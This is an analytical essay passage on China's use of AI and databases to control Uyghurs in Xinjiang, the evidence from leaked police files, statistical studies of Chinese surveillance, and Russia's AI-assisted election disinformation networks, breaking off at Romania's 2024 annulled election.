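Records of how a government decides to use force against people usually stay secret, but since 2018 insiders and a hacker have passed researchers thousands of police files from Xinjiang, in north-western China. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live there. The files are the best evidence for the first half of claim 5, that China uses AI to control its own population. They leave little doubt that the state controls people in Xinjiang, but much of that control needed less AI than the claim suggests.

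### From a phone call to a camp

The Xinjiang police choose many of their targets with a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), built by CETC, a state-owned military contractor. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the system by analysing the phone app that officers use. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The app's digital certificate matched that of another app from the same Chinese developer, and a person who knew the police app recognised the screenshots. The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officers but not everything the central system did to select people.

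The system first collects data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones. Officials also visit homes and enter details such as a resident's blood type, political affiliation and car colour. The police link all this to the person's national identity number.

The system then looks for unexpected behaviour. At petrol stations, for example, drivers have to swipe their identity cards, so the system can check whether the person buying fuel is the car's registered owner. It also flags people whose phones go silent, who stay abroad "too long", or whose relatives have a new phone number. The app lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. It also singles out 36 types of person for special attention, including those who seldom use the front door and those who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

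A flag reaches an officer's phone as an "investigative mission", with the person's details and the reason for suspicion. If the reason is high electricity use, the officer finds out why and picks an answer from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or "no explanation". The officer also records whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints the response can be faster. Human Rights Watch (2019) found three possible instructions in the code for a person the system recognises: collect information, hold for interrogation or arrest immediately. After the police released a man called Alim from detention, he moved around freely for a week until he set off an alarm at a shopping centre. An officer told him they updated the list every day.

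One leaked document counts what happened to the people flagged in a single week, 19 to 25 June 2017, in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The totals come from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017):

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64% |
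| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |
| Total flagged | 24,412 | |

Some of the prefecture figures do not add up to these totals, but the discrepancies are too small to matter. Excluding the people officials could not detain, 83% were sent to the camps. Officials checked the names before acting, so people formally made the decisions. But the bulletin has no category for anyone they cleared, and it complains of "mediocre handling" by those doing the checks. Human review of a machine's suggestions does not protect people if the reviewers' superiors want the suggestions carried out.

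The officials became less diligent over time. One of them told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that local arrest quotas had led them to detain drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with neighbours. Later they rarely marked anyone as suspicious, and completed their missions by asking leading questions such as "You didn't go anywhere?"

### Whether the files are genuine

Bulletin No. 14 is part of the China Cables, a set of classified documents published in November 2019. An anonymous source in Xinjiang leaked them through Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur living in exile. They consist of a manual for running the camps and four bulletins about the IJOP. Several carry handwritten orders from Zhu Hailun, then one of the region's most powerful officials. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, said they "adhere 100%" to the official templates he had seen, according to Inkyfada's *China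 Cables* (2019).

The Aksu list is a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees that Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, received from an anonymous source and passed on to Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes how the list was checked. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. Researchers found 14 of the list's 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the messaging app WeChat, mostly with photographs and names consistent with the list. They also called a foreign number recorded against a woman they call Ms T., and her sister answered. According to the list, the system had flagged Ms T. for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from that number in March 2017.

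The largest cache, the Xinjiang Police Files, came from a hacker who broke into police computers in two counties and gave the contents to the German researcher Adrian Zenz. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) describes tens of thousands of files, including more than 5,000 photographs of people taken in by the police. Spreadsheets covering almost the entire population of one county, Konasheher, indicate that the authorities were holding over 12% of its non-Han adults in camps, detention centres or prisons in 2017 and 2018. That share is not a reliable estimate for the whole of Xinjiang, because Konasheher is in Kashgar, the prefecture with by far the most people in the bulletin.

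Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, which is openly hostile to the Chinese government, so outside checks on the material are important. A consortium of news organisations worked independently to match the photographs to places. Zenz compared identity numbers, camera data and satellite images, but admits that a forger could have built false files from information that was already public. A leaked speech by China's police minister is harder to confirm than some of the other items. The best outside support for it is a local government's summary that repeats key phrases, as ChinaFile reports.

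A forger could probably produce one convincing bulletin, but would find it far harder to fake thousands of police photographs, the phone number of a real detainee's sister and the working code of an app, and make them all consistent with the same system.

### The UN assessment and China's reply

The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) based its conclusions partly on these documents and partly on its own interviews. Two-thirds of the 26 former camp detainees it interviewed described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment. The office found that China had arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, and that this "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It was more cautious about the technology, writing that the documents "suggest key elements" of a pattern of invasive electronic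 surveillance.

China says it was fighting terrorism within the law. The State Council Information Office's *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (2019) has a chapter on action "in Accordance with the Law". When the UN assessment came out, a Chinese diplomat said it "smears and slanders China" and relied on lies from anti-China forces, according to CGTN's *China firmly opposes UN's so-called 'assessment' on Xinjiang* (2022). The government still held that position in 2024. When the UN's human rights chief renewed his call for an investigation that year, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that people in Xinjiang "live a happy life", VOA reported.

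In May 2014, terrorists with cars and explosives killed 39 people at a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. But the Aksu list gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the detentions, and the authorities did not allege in any of those cases that the person had committed or plotted violence. Most were relatives of someone else under suspicion. Others were detained for studying the Quran without permission, or for being young and "untrustworthy".

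Following the law offers little protection, according to OHCHR, because China's anti-terrorism laws are so vague that officials can treat almost anything as extremism. Human Rights Watch adds that China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve an arrest, and says it found no sign that either had given approval.

An official Chinese statement also supports some of the exiles' evidence. In April 2021 the authorities responded to the Xinjiang Victims Database, which relatives abroad use to look for missing people. They said that 1,342 of its 12,050 entries were fabricated but confirmed that the other 10,708 people existed. They said that 3,244 of these people had criminal convictions and 238 had died, but did not release the names or the court judgments.

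### How much of this is AI

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the IJOP appeared to work by fixed rules of the form "if a, then b", although Chinese officials have advertised their policing as "predictive" and critics often accept that description. Under one such rule, police investigate a driver who is not the car's owner. Someone has to write each rule, because the system does not learn them from data.

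The bulletins mostly describe database matching, in which a computer compares lists. The same Command's *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. An ordinary 1990s database program could have produced either list, given the records.

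Some of the cameras and checkpoints that feed the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) use face recognition, which depends on trained neural networks, as the target detectors in drones do. Human Rights Watch originally said that the IJOP police app also used face recognition, made by the Chinese company Megvii, but corrected its report after finding that the Megvii code in the app was inoperable.

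Evidence is scarcest for learned prediction, in which software predicts from past cases who is likely to cause trouble. CETC opened a laboratory in Urumqi in 2017 for such research, and researchers linked to the company and the police published an article on judging people's threat level from their electricity use. The central system may have used such methods, but the leaked files do not show that a learned model was used to select people for detention.

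Better prediction would not have made the detentions much more accurate. Suppose that 100 people in a population of a million are planning violence, and that a system detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which is better than any police software is known to do. The system would flag 10,089 people, of whom 9,999 would be innocent.

The sophistication of policing software may matter little compared with what officials are allowed to do with its results. Until 2019 the Chicago police used an algorithm to score nearly 400,000 people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. This was closer to statistical prediction than anything in the bulletins. It exposed people to unfair police attention, but the police could not send anyone to a camp without trial because of a high score.

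These records are also weak evidence for claim 3, that competition makes states give up restraint. Human Rights Watch traces China's surveillance to fear of unrest at home, especially after the protests of 1989, those in Tibet in 2008 and the Urumqi riots of 2009. Foreign rivalry may have contributed indirectly, since the IJOP borrowed from a Chinese military doctrine for linking sensors and commanders. But the party was closely monitoring its citizens long before there was talk of an AI race.

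### Social credit

China's social credit system, which the government laid out in a 2014 plan, is a loose collection of records and blacklists meant to make people and companies obey laws and pay their debts. Much of it concerns companies. China has no single national score for citizens, although many people outside the country believe that the government gives everyone one, which falls when they jaywalk or criticise the Communist Party.

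The part that affects individuals most is a blacklist run by the Supreme People's Court. It names people who have failed to obey a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt the court thinks they can afford. They can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets until they comply. The list can hurt critics too. The investigative journalist Liu Hu was put on it after losing a defamation case.

The myth has two main sources. Some cities, such as Rongcheng in eastern China, gave residents points for volunteering and deducted them for offences, though the rewards and penalties were mostly small. The finance company Ant also offered a voluntary score, Sesame Credit, which foreign reporters often mistook for a government score.

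The Aksu list provides a small test of whether social credit was behind the detentions in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch checked nearly 200 identity numbers from the list against the court's blacklist and found two matches, which is about what one would expect if the camps and the blacklist were largely unrelated.

### Language models as censors and police clerks

The leaked Xinjiang files end in 2018 or 2019, before language models were good enough to help much. Filters with fixed rules can only catch what somebody thought to list. A filter that blocks "June 4th", the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, will miss "May 35th", a joke that Chinese internet users invented to get round it. A language model can often work out what the writer means. A censor can give it a post and a description of forbidden topics, ask for a category and a level of urgency, and send only the doubtful cases to a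 person.

By the end of 2024, someone in China was building a system that used a language model to look for sensitive material about politics, social life and the military. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that a researcher had found the system's database of 133,000 examples on an unsecured server. One example was a complaint about corrupt police officers who extorted money from business owners. The model's instructions mentioned "public opinion work", a Chinese Communist Party term that covers censorship and propaganda, but nobody has established who built the system.

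In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that receives money from the Australian government, published a broader study, *The Party's AI*. It found that AI now does much of the censorship on Chinese platforms, although companies still need human reviewers for coded language and hard cases. It also described AI tools at each stage of criminal justice, from policing to courts and prisons, and government-backed work on models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Speakers of those languages used to have a little protection because the state had too few censors who could read them. ASPI relied largely on official documents, company material and its own tests of Chinese models, which are better evidence of what the state is building than of how well it works.

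OpenAI also has evidence of this activity, because some of the people involved used ChatGPT. In February 2025 it reported banning accounts whose users had sought help with code and sales material for a tool to monitor protests in Western countries. The users said the tool sent reports to Chinese security services. In October 2025 it described a user who wanted help planning a "warning model" for the movements of Uyghurs, which would compare travel bookings with police records. The plan is essentially the database matching of 2017, with a language model used to write the proposal. OpenAI could not confirm that any government agency built the system.

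In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against the government's critics. The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and an attempt to frighten a dissident in the United States by posing as American immigration officials. The user had mostly used ChatGPT for editing. OpenAI has a commercial and political interest in drawing attention to Chinese misuse of AI, and nobody outside the company can inspect the chats. But people have little reason to invent such operations when they think their chats are private.

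Procurement notices document some of the ordinary police work. A January 2020 notice showed that CETC was building an IJOP for Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim minority, for about $43 million. Since early 2025, police forces have advertised and sought systems based on DeepSeek and other Chinese models, often for drafting paperwork and searching case files. The Xinjiang official complained that his colleagues could not get through all their missions properly. Software that reads files and writes reports would remove a limit that officials' exhaustion had placed on the system.

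### China's rules on face recognition

China does restrict some uses of face recognition, under rules from its internet regulator and police ministry that took effect on 1 June 2025. An organisation can't make face recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would do, and nobody may install it in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets. Anyone holding the face data of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

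These rules do protect people from shops, landlords and employers, and in some ways they are stricter than American federal law, which has no general rule on the subject. They do much less to limit the police. They allow face recognition in public places when it is necessary for public security, and China's 2021 privacy law lets state bodies process personal data without consent when their legal duties require it. China therefore does restrain the use of AI, but the party restrains companies and citizens far more than itself.

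### Foreign suppliers

Western companies and researchers helped build this system. The American company Thermo Fisher sold DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police while they were collecting samples from residents aged 12 to 65. In 2019 it said it would stop these sales. A Yale geneticist shared DNA samples with a researcher from China's police ministry, and the work helped the ministry identify Uyghurs from their genes. The model of "intelligence-led policing" that China adopted in the 2000s came from Britain.

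An Associated Press investigation in September 2025 drew on leaked emails from Landasoft, a Chinese company that had once sold IBM's i2 software, which maps connections between people, phones and events. It found that Landasoft went on to develop a similar product, which the Xinjiang police used in the IJOP. IBM said it had ended the relationship in 2014 and later barred sales to the police in Xinjiang. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, make such a ban harder to enforce. According to OpenAI, the protest-monitoring tool it reported in February 2025 appeared to run on a version of Llama, a model that the American company Meta gives away.

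Most of these sales took place before Washington and Beijing regarded AI as a race, and the sellers wanted a large market. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance companies, citing abuses in Xinjiang, and it has since limited sales of advanced chips to China for military reasons. Rivalry with China probably made American governments stricter about some of this trade, which is the opposite of what claim 3 predicts.

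## Statistical studies of China's surveillance

The leaked files show how police in one region chose people to detain, but not whether surveillance reduces protest in the rest of China or how police spending affects the companies that supply the software. Economists and political scientists have studied both questions by comparing hundreds of Chinese cities and counties over time.

### Protests and police purchases

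In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other. They searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those won by 7,837 face-recognition companies, and found 28,023 from the police and other security agencies. One 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. It listed 9,267 local incidents between 2014 and 2020, including demands and threats as well as protests.

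Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) had about 18 more incidents of unrest than usual in one quarter, its police signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7.

This could be a coincidence, since a booming city may have both more labour disputes and more money for software. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to rule that out. Suppose protests break out across China one day, and a thunderstorm keeps people at home in one city but not in another. The storm has nothing to do with police budgets, so if police in the dry city then buy more software, the protest is probably the reason. An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day.

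With this method, the same rise in unrest led to about 1.3 more contracts. This figure is uncertain because it depends on how the method randomly divides the data. When the researchers tried 100 different divisions, the median estimate was about 0.8, close to the result of the simple comparison.

They used the weather again to test whether the software worked, comparing the effect of weather that favoured protest in places with more and less police AI. Simply comparing cities with and without the software would have been misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. If such weather adds eight incidents in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, it adds only six in one with a standard deviation more. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without the software made no clear difference, and neither did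 AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside public security. This last result makes it less likely that the calmer cities were calmer just because they were better run.

However, the main estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from almost zero to about half. In average weather, the additional AI was associated with only about 0.15 fewer incidents a quarter, and in some versions of the calculation there was no clear fall. Police departments that buy a lot of AI may also do other things to stop protests, although accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. Separate research, which counted cameras in 8.2 million street-view images, also found fewer protests in Chinese cities with more face recognition, especially where cameras were densest.

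### More arrests, slower growth in welfare

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied how local governments use information from surveillance. Xu argues that all dictators face opponents who hide their views. A government that can't tell committed opponents from mild critics has to keep almost everyone reasonably content, for example by paying for welfare. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone content. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less generous public services.

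Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase consisted mostly of population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by the end of 2005, and about 280 finished later. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts then rose between 3.6% and 11.6% more in counties in the early prefectures than in the rest. The range comes from two methods that tend to err in opposite directions. Security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more per county in the early prefectures, while welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less.

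The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted detentions in a database of political prisoners kept by a commission of the US Congress. Each pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year. Xu describes this as almost a doubling, since the average county detained 0.13. That is only about 60 more recorded cases a year across all the pilot counties. The true number is probably higher, because the database depends on human rights groups hearing of a case. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu could not tell whether the police had already arrested most dissidents or the dissidents had learned to hide.

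Very little of this surveillance used AI. The spending data end in 2007, and face recognition was added to the cameras late. As in Xinjiang, ordinary databases seem to have been enough to change how officials treated people.

Surveillance may also change behaviour without arrests. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) studied two pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. People complied more with the government when the surveillance was new, but the effect faded as they got used to it and reconsidered the risk of disobeying. In later work, summarised in Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022), Xu found that digital surveillance deters people from taking part in politics. Xu argued that it can spread quickly because people find it unintrusive and put up little resistance.

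### What Chinese citizens say about it

Surveys seem to support Xu's point about resistance. In a nationally representative 2018 survey, 82% of Chinese respondents supported camera surveillance in public places, and more than half supported collecting intelligence on everyone in the country. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, asked internet users in four countries about face recognition. Acceptance was highest in China, followed by Britain (50%), the United States (47%) and Germany, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?*. Kostka thinks familiarity explains much of the gap, since 78% of the Chinese respondents had knowingly encountered the technology, often when paying in shops, compared with 45% of the Germans.

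Many people who accept face recognition still worry about it. Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says* reported that 80% of respondents to a Chinese newspaper's survey had concerns, mainly about their personal data. These concerns are consistent with the 2025 face-recognition rules, which protect people from companies much more than from the police.

Some of the support probably reflects real benefits. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in cities with denser camera networks. To test whether the cameras contributed to the fall, they used the fact that cities with existing camera manufacturers tended to install more cameras. An earlier version of the paper, by Feng, Ma and colleagues, also linked the cameras to greater satisfaction with the government. But the University of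 Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety* reports that, among migrants from elsewhere in China, cameras reassured only those with strong social ties.

Support for social credit also depends on what people have heard about it. Almost 80% of Chinese citizens support it in opinion surveys, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) told some of 750 students how the government could use the system for repression, and those students' support fell significantly. Telling others that the system helps maintain social order did not raise their support, perhaps because they had already heard this. In a wider survey, people who had learned about social credit from state media supported it more.

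People may not tell an interviewer the truth about a government that is watching them. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing their opinion. Researchers give half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus a sensitive one, such as one supporting the Communist Party. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% must agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which ones do.

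*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* found that support for the party was above 90% when researchers asked directly but only 50% to 70% in list experiments. Even the lower figures may be too high, since some respondents may not trust that list experiments are anonymous. By the same method, about 40% said that fear of repression kept them from joining protests against the government. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2023) also found that people exaggerate their trust in the central government, but that a majority still trusts it.

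Neither of these experiments asked about surveillance. The largest gap that USC Dornsife reports for support for the party is 28.5 percentage points. If people exaggerated their support for social credit by the same amount, true support would be around 52% rather than 80%. They might exaggerate less, because cameras are a less dangerous subject than the party. Many Chinese people probably do accept surveillance, but we can't safely say that four out of five do.

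### Which governments buy Chinese and American systems

Foreign governments buy the technology too. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compiles announcements of international deals in surveillance AI, mostly face recognition, from 2008 to 2021. The table covers buyers among the world's 100 largest economies.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
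| Export deals | 238 | 211 |
| Buying countries | 83 | 57 |
| Average deals per mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Average deals per autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

China and the United States make similar numbers of deals but sell to different customers. American sales go mostly to mature democracies, which are richer. After allowing for wealth, distance and sales of other advanced technologies, Beraja and colleagues found that the United States favours neither mature democracies nor other governments. China is about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, and its other advanced exports show no such pattern.

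American companies may be less likely to disclose sales to autocrats, which would exaggerate the difference between them and Chinese companies. Three of the 23 American companies in the data, including IBM, have announced limits on such sales, but the Chinese pattern predates the first of these announcements, in 2018.

Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation increased the chance of a Chinese deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases from the United States did not rise with unrest.

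But the harm associated with these purchases was not clearly specific to Chinese systems. Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest, and they deteriorated by a similar though less certain amount in those that bought American ones. A government that wants to control its opponents may use either country's systems in much the same way. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the imports caused the decline, since a government that is becoming more repressive might both buy cameras and rig elections.

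Their most striking comparison is based on very few countries. Only 1 of the 21 countries that bought an above-average amount during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. A gap at least that large would appear by chance almost one time in five.

### From police contracts to military power

None of these studies tests whether surveillance makes conflict between states more likely. The nearest result is that autocracies and weak democracies also imported more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, but those governments were presumably worried about their own citizens. The research is good evidence that China uses AI to control its population, which is part of claim 5, but it provides no direct evidence for claim 4, that an AI race raises the risk of war.

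It also provides little evidence about claim 3, that competition makes states give up restraint. Police bought face recognition after local unrest, which suggests a domestic motive. But Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures in the same quarter, so their estimates exclude anything that affected the whole country equally, such as fear of the United States. Their method can show that unrest is one reason for the purchases, but it can't rule out foreign rivalry as another.

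The best argument for an indirect link concerns the companies that supply the police. Facial recognition software improves with more pictures, and the police have street video that no private company could collect. A company that wins a police contract gets money and often access to this data. It can use what it learns in products for shops or banks, and a stronger AI industry can then supply the army. A government that buys surveillance because it fears its own people could therefore become a stronger competitor abroad without intending to race.

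*AI-tocracy* supports the first half of this argument. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it released about 10 more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 49%. About half of them were for commercial customers. Such companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another part of the government. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that rivals without contracts produced less as a result.

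Some of the gain may come from which companies the police choose. Companies with police contracts still released about 10 more products than companies that won other government contracts in the same places. Adjusting for the size of the company and the contract reduced the difference to about 4, and in one version of the analysis it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Beraja and colleagues think this adjustment removes part of the real effect, since a bigger contract is one way a company benefits. They also caution that most of the new products were small improvements, and that repression is not the main source of Chinese innovation in AI.

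No comparable study has tested the second half of the argument, that commercial software leads to military power. This claim is most plausible for drones, whose target detectors work much like face recognition, and weaker for language models, which learn mainly from text. The data in *AI-tocracy* also predate the current generation of language models. *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China* (2026), a translation of an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, reports that these models are now taking over some of the work of coordinating police from command centres. Police files might help the models' developers as street video helped the face-recognition companies, but the published studies do not cover this.

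The mechanism also operates outside autocracies. Beraja and colleagues compare it with DARPA, the Pentagon research agency whose projects led to the internet. American military contracts are more directly connected to an arms race than Chinese police contracts are, because the Pentagon pays for technology it intends to use against other states.

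## Investigations of Russian election interference

The other half of claim 5 is that Russia uses AI to spread disinformation in other countries' elections. Investigators have documented the interference in detail, but it is less clear how much of it depends on AI. The best-known case, interference in the 2016 US presidential election, involved no generative AI (software that produces text, pictures or sound on request).

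### The 2016 election

Russia ran two operations against the 2016 US presidential election. In the first, the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, paid hundreds of people to post on social media, many of them posing as Americans. They ran pages about race, religion and guns, bought advertisements and persuaded real Americans to hold rallies.

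The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, ran the second operation. Its officers sent emails that tricked Democratic Party staff into giving up their passwords, then stole thousands of messages and released them through WikiLeaks and false identities they had created. Most of the messages were genuine, so "disinformation" is a poor description of the leaks.

The agency's writers did this work in shifts, and no software of the time could have replaced them. Russia was therefore interfering in elections before generative AI was useful and before governments talked much about an AI race. This makes its conduct poor evidence for claim 3, that competition in AI makes states give up restraint.

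In 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 people and three companies over the posts, and 12 GRU officers over the hacking. The second indictment alleges that someone using a GRU unit's server in Moscow searched for several odd English phrases hours before they appeared in the first post by "Guccifer 2.0", who claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. None of the Russians charged has stood trial. When one of Prigozhin's companies sent lawyers to contest the charges, prosecutors dropped the case against it, partly to avoid revealing sensitive information.

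Vladimir Putin has always denied that the Russian state interfered, although in 2017 he suggested that patriotic private hackers might have done so. For years Prigozhin also denied involvement, but in November 2022 he said that he had interfered in American elections and would continue. A few months later he said he had founded the Internet Research Agency. Although Prigozhin liked to boast, his statements match the indictment. They do not show that Putin ordered the interference.

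### From a website to a government

Attribution means establishing who was behind an operation, and with what confidence. The evidence comes in several kinds:

| Evidence | What it can show | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Indictments | Names, dates and methods | Strong when detailed, but the accused rarely come to court, so nobody tests them |
| Payment records | Who paid for servers, staff or posts | Often the best link to a government, unless a middleman paid |
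| Domain and hosting records | Which websites share an operator | Strong on links between sites, weak on who employs the operator |
| Leaked internal papers | Orders, aims and clients | Strong on intentions, weak on results, because staff exaggerate to their bosses |
| Platform data | Languages, logins and links between accounts | Good, but usually only the company can check it, and users can hide their location |
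| Intelligence findings | Who gave the orders | Hard for outsiders to judge, because the sources stay secret |

On 19 June 2024, ten days after Emmanuel Macron called an early parliamentary election in France, someone registered a website address containing "ensemble-24", while his coalition's real site used "ensemble-2024". The copy offered a 100-euro "Macron bonus" for votes. Its two IP addresses also hosted a fake German newspaper and were close to those of other fake sites. From these domain records, investigators attributed the page with high confidence to a network called CopyCop, according to the SGDSN, the French government's defence and national security secretariat.

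The hosting records connect the page to other pages, but connecting it to the GRU takes evidence about money or orders. A joint report in NATO's collection of military lessons therefore recommends using several sources to attribute Russian operations. These sources need to be independent, because agreement between two governments adds little if both rely on the same leaked file.

### Doppelganger

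Doppelganger, a Russian network active since 2022, publishes false articles, usually against Ukraine, on copies of the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*. Its operators register a web address similar to the real one and copy the newspaper's design, which can be done without AI. They then spread links to the articles through fake accounts.

The network used AI as a cheap way to translate and write content. Michigan Public (2024) reported that it had used OpenAI's tools to translate articles from Russian into English and French, turn articles into Facebook posts and write comments in several languages. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency had needed staff with good English for such tasks.

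The evidence of who was behind the network is unusually strong. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 of its domains and published internal papers from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, including notes of meetings with officials in Putin's administration. Journalists obtained another set of the company's files that month. In them, the company claimed to have produced almost 34 million comments in four months, a number meant to impress its clients. The files are much weaker evidence of whether anyone read the material than of who ordered it.

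### How Storm-1516 spreads a story

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian campaign that invents scandals and supports them with staged or faked videos. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations carried out between August 2023 and March 2025. Thirty-five were meant to discredit Ukraine, and at least 20 targeted elections in Europe and the United States, according to the SGDSN, France's defence and national security secretariat.

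One of its stories was an invented claim that Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister, had used sexual services on a trip to Nigeria. The operators posted it on 29 July 2024 from a new, disposable YouTube account. The next day, an article repeating the claim appeared on the website of a Nigerian newspaper. From 31 July, other accounts spread the story to a wider audience and cited the newspaper, so a reader who checked the source would have found what looked like local reporting.

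The French investigators call the middle step laundering and found it in at least half of the 77 operations. Laundering a story is cheap. The website The South African published a false story that Germany would admit 1.9 million Kenyan workers, and later acknowledged that an intermediary had paid it about 620 euros. The owner of an American account on X said he had received $100 to post a video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally in the United States.

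Much of this is old-fashioned fraud. The investigators estimate that more than half of the operations used people recruited to read a script, play a whistle-blower or appear in a staged scene. Many of the actors who spoke French or English had strong eastern European accents.

The first of the operation's two main uses of AI is faking people. In October 2024 a video showed a man accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of abusing him when he was a pupil. The video used the name of a real former pupil of the school, and the operators had probably generated the face from his photographs. Microsoft counted nearly 5 million views on X in less than 24 hours, according to AlterNet's *Russian and Iranian entities sanctioned for 2024 election interference attempts*.

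The other use is filling websites. CopyCop, run by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, had more than 290 fake news sites by early 2025. They mostly carry real news reworded by AI, which makes an occasional false story look like normal reporting. If each site needed ten articles a day and one person could reword 20, the network would need 145 full-time writers. A language model can do the same work for very little money, so this is probably where AI has changed Russian operations most.

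Fake articles can also give a stolen identity a publication record. Someone used a real reporter's name and photograph for a story linking Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and set up 91 earlier fake articles under the same name. The story had over a million views before the site closed later that day, according to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*.

There is good evidence that the GRU paid for some of this. In December 2024 the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* announced sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow and stated that GRU money had helped pay for at least 100 websites, a server running AI tools and the rent of the flat that housed it. The Washington Post had already reported on leaked documents showing GRU payments to Dougan. However, the Treasury did not publish its evidence, and the newspaper's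 documents came from a European intelligence service, so the two accounts may share a source.

Dougan has long said that he works independently. In December 2025 Russia gave him a state medal, ostensibly for his "fight in the information war", according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. The medal does not prove that Russia controls him, but it makes his account harder to believe. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) formally condemned the operation. VIGINUM could not confirm the direct involvement of the GRU officer accused of coordinating it.

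### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom polls had placed far behind, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with nearly 23% of the vote. On 2 December the Constitutional Court declined to annul the result. Two days later the president declassified intelligence files on the campaign, and on 6 December the court cancelled the whole election, when Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

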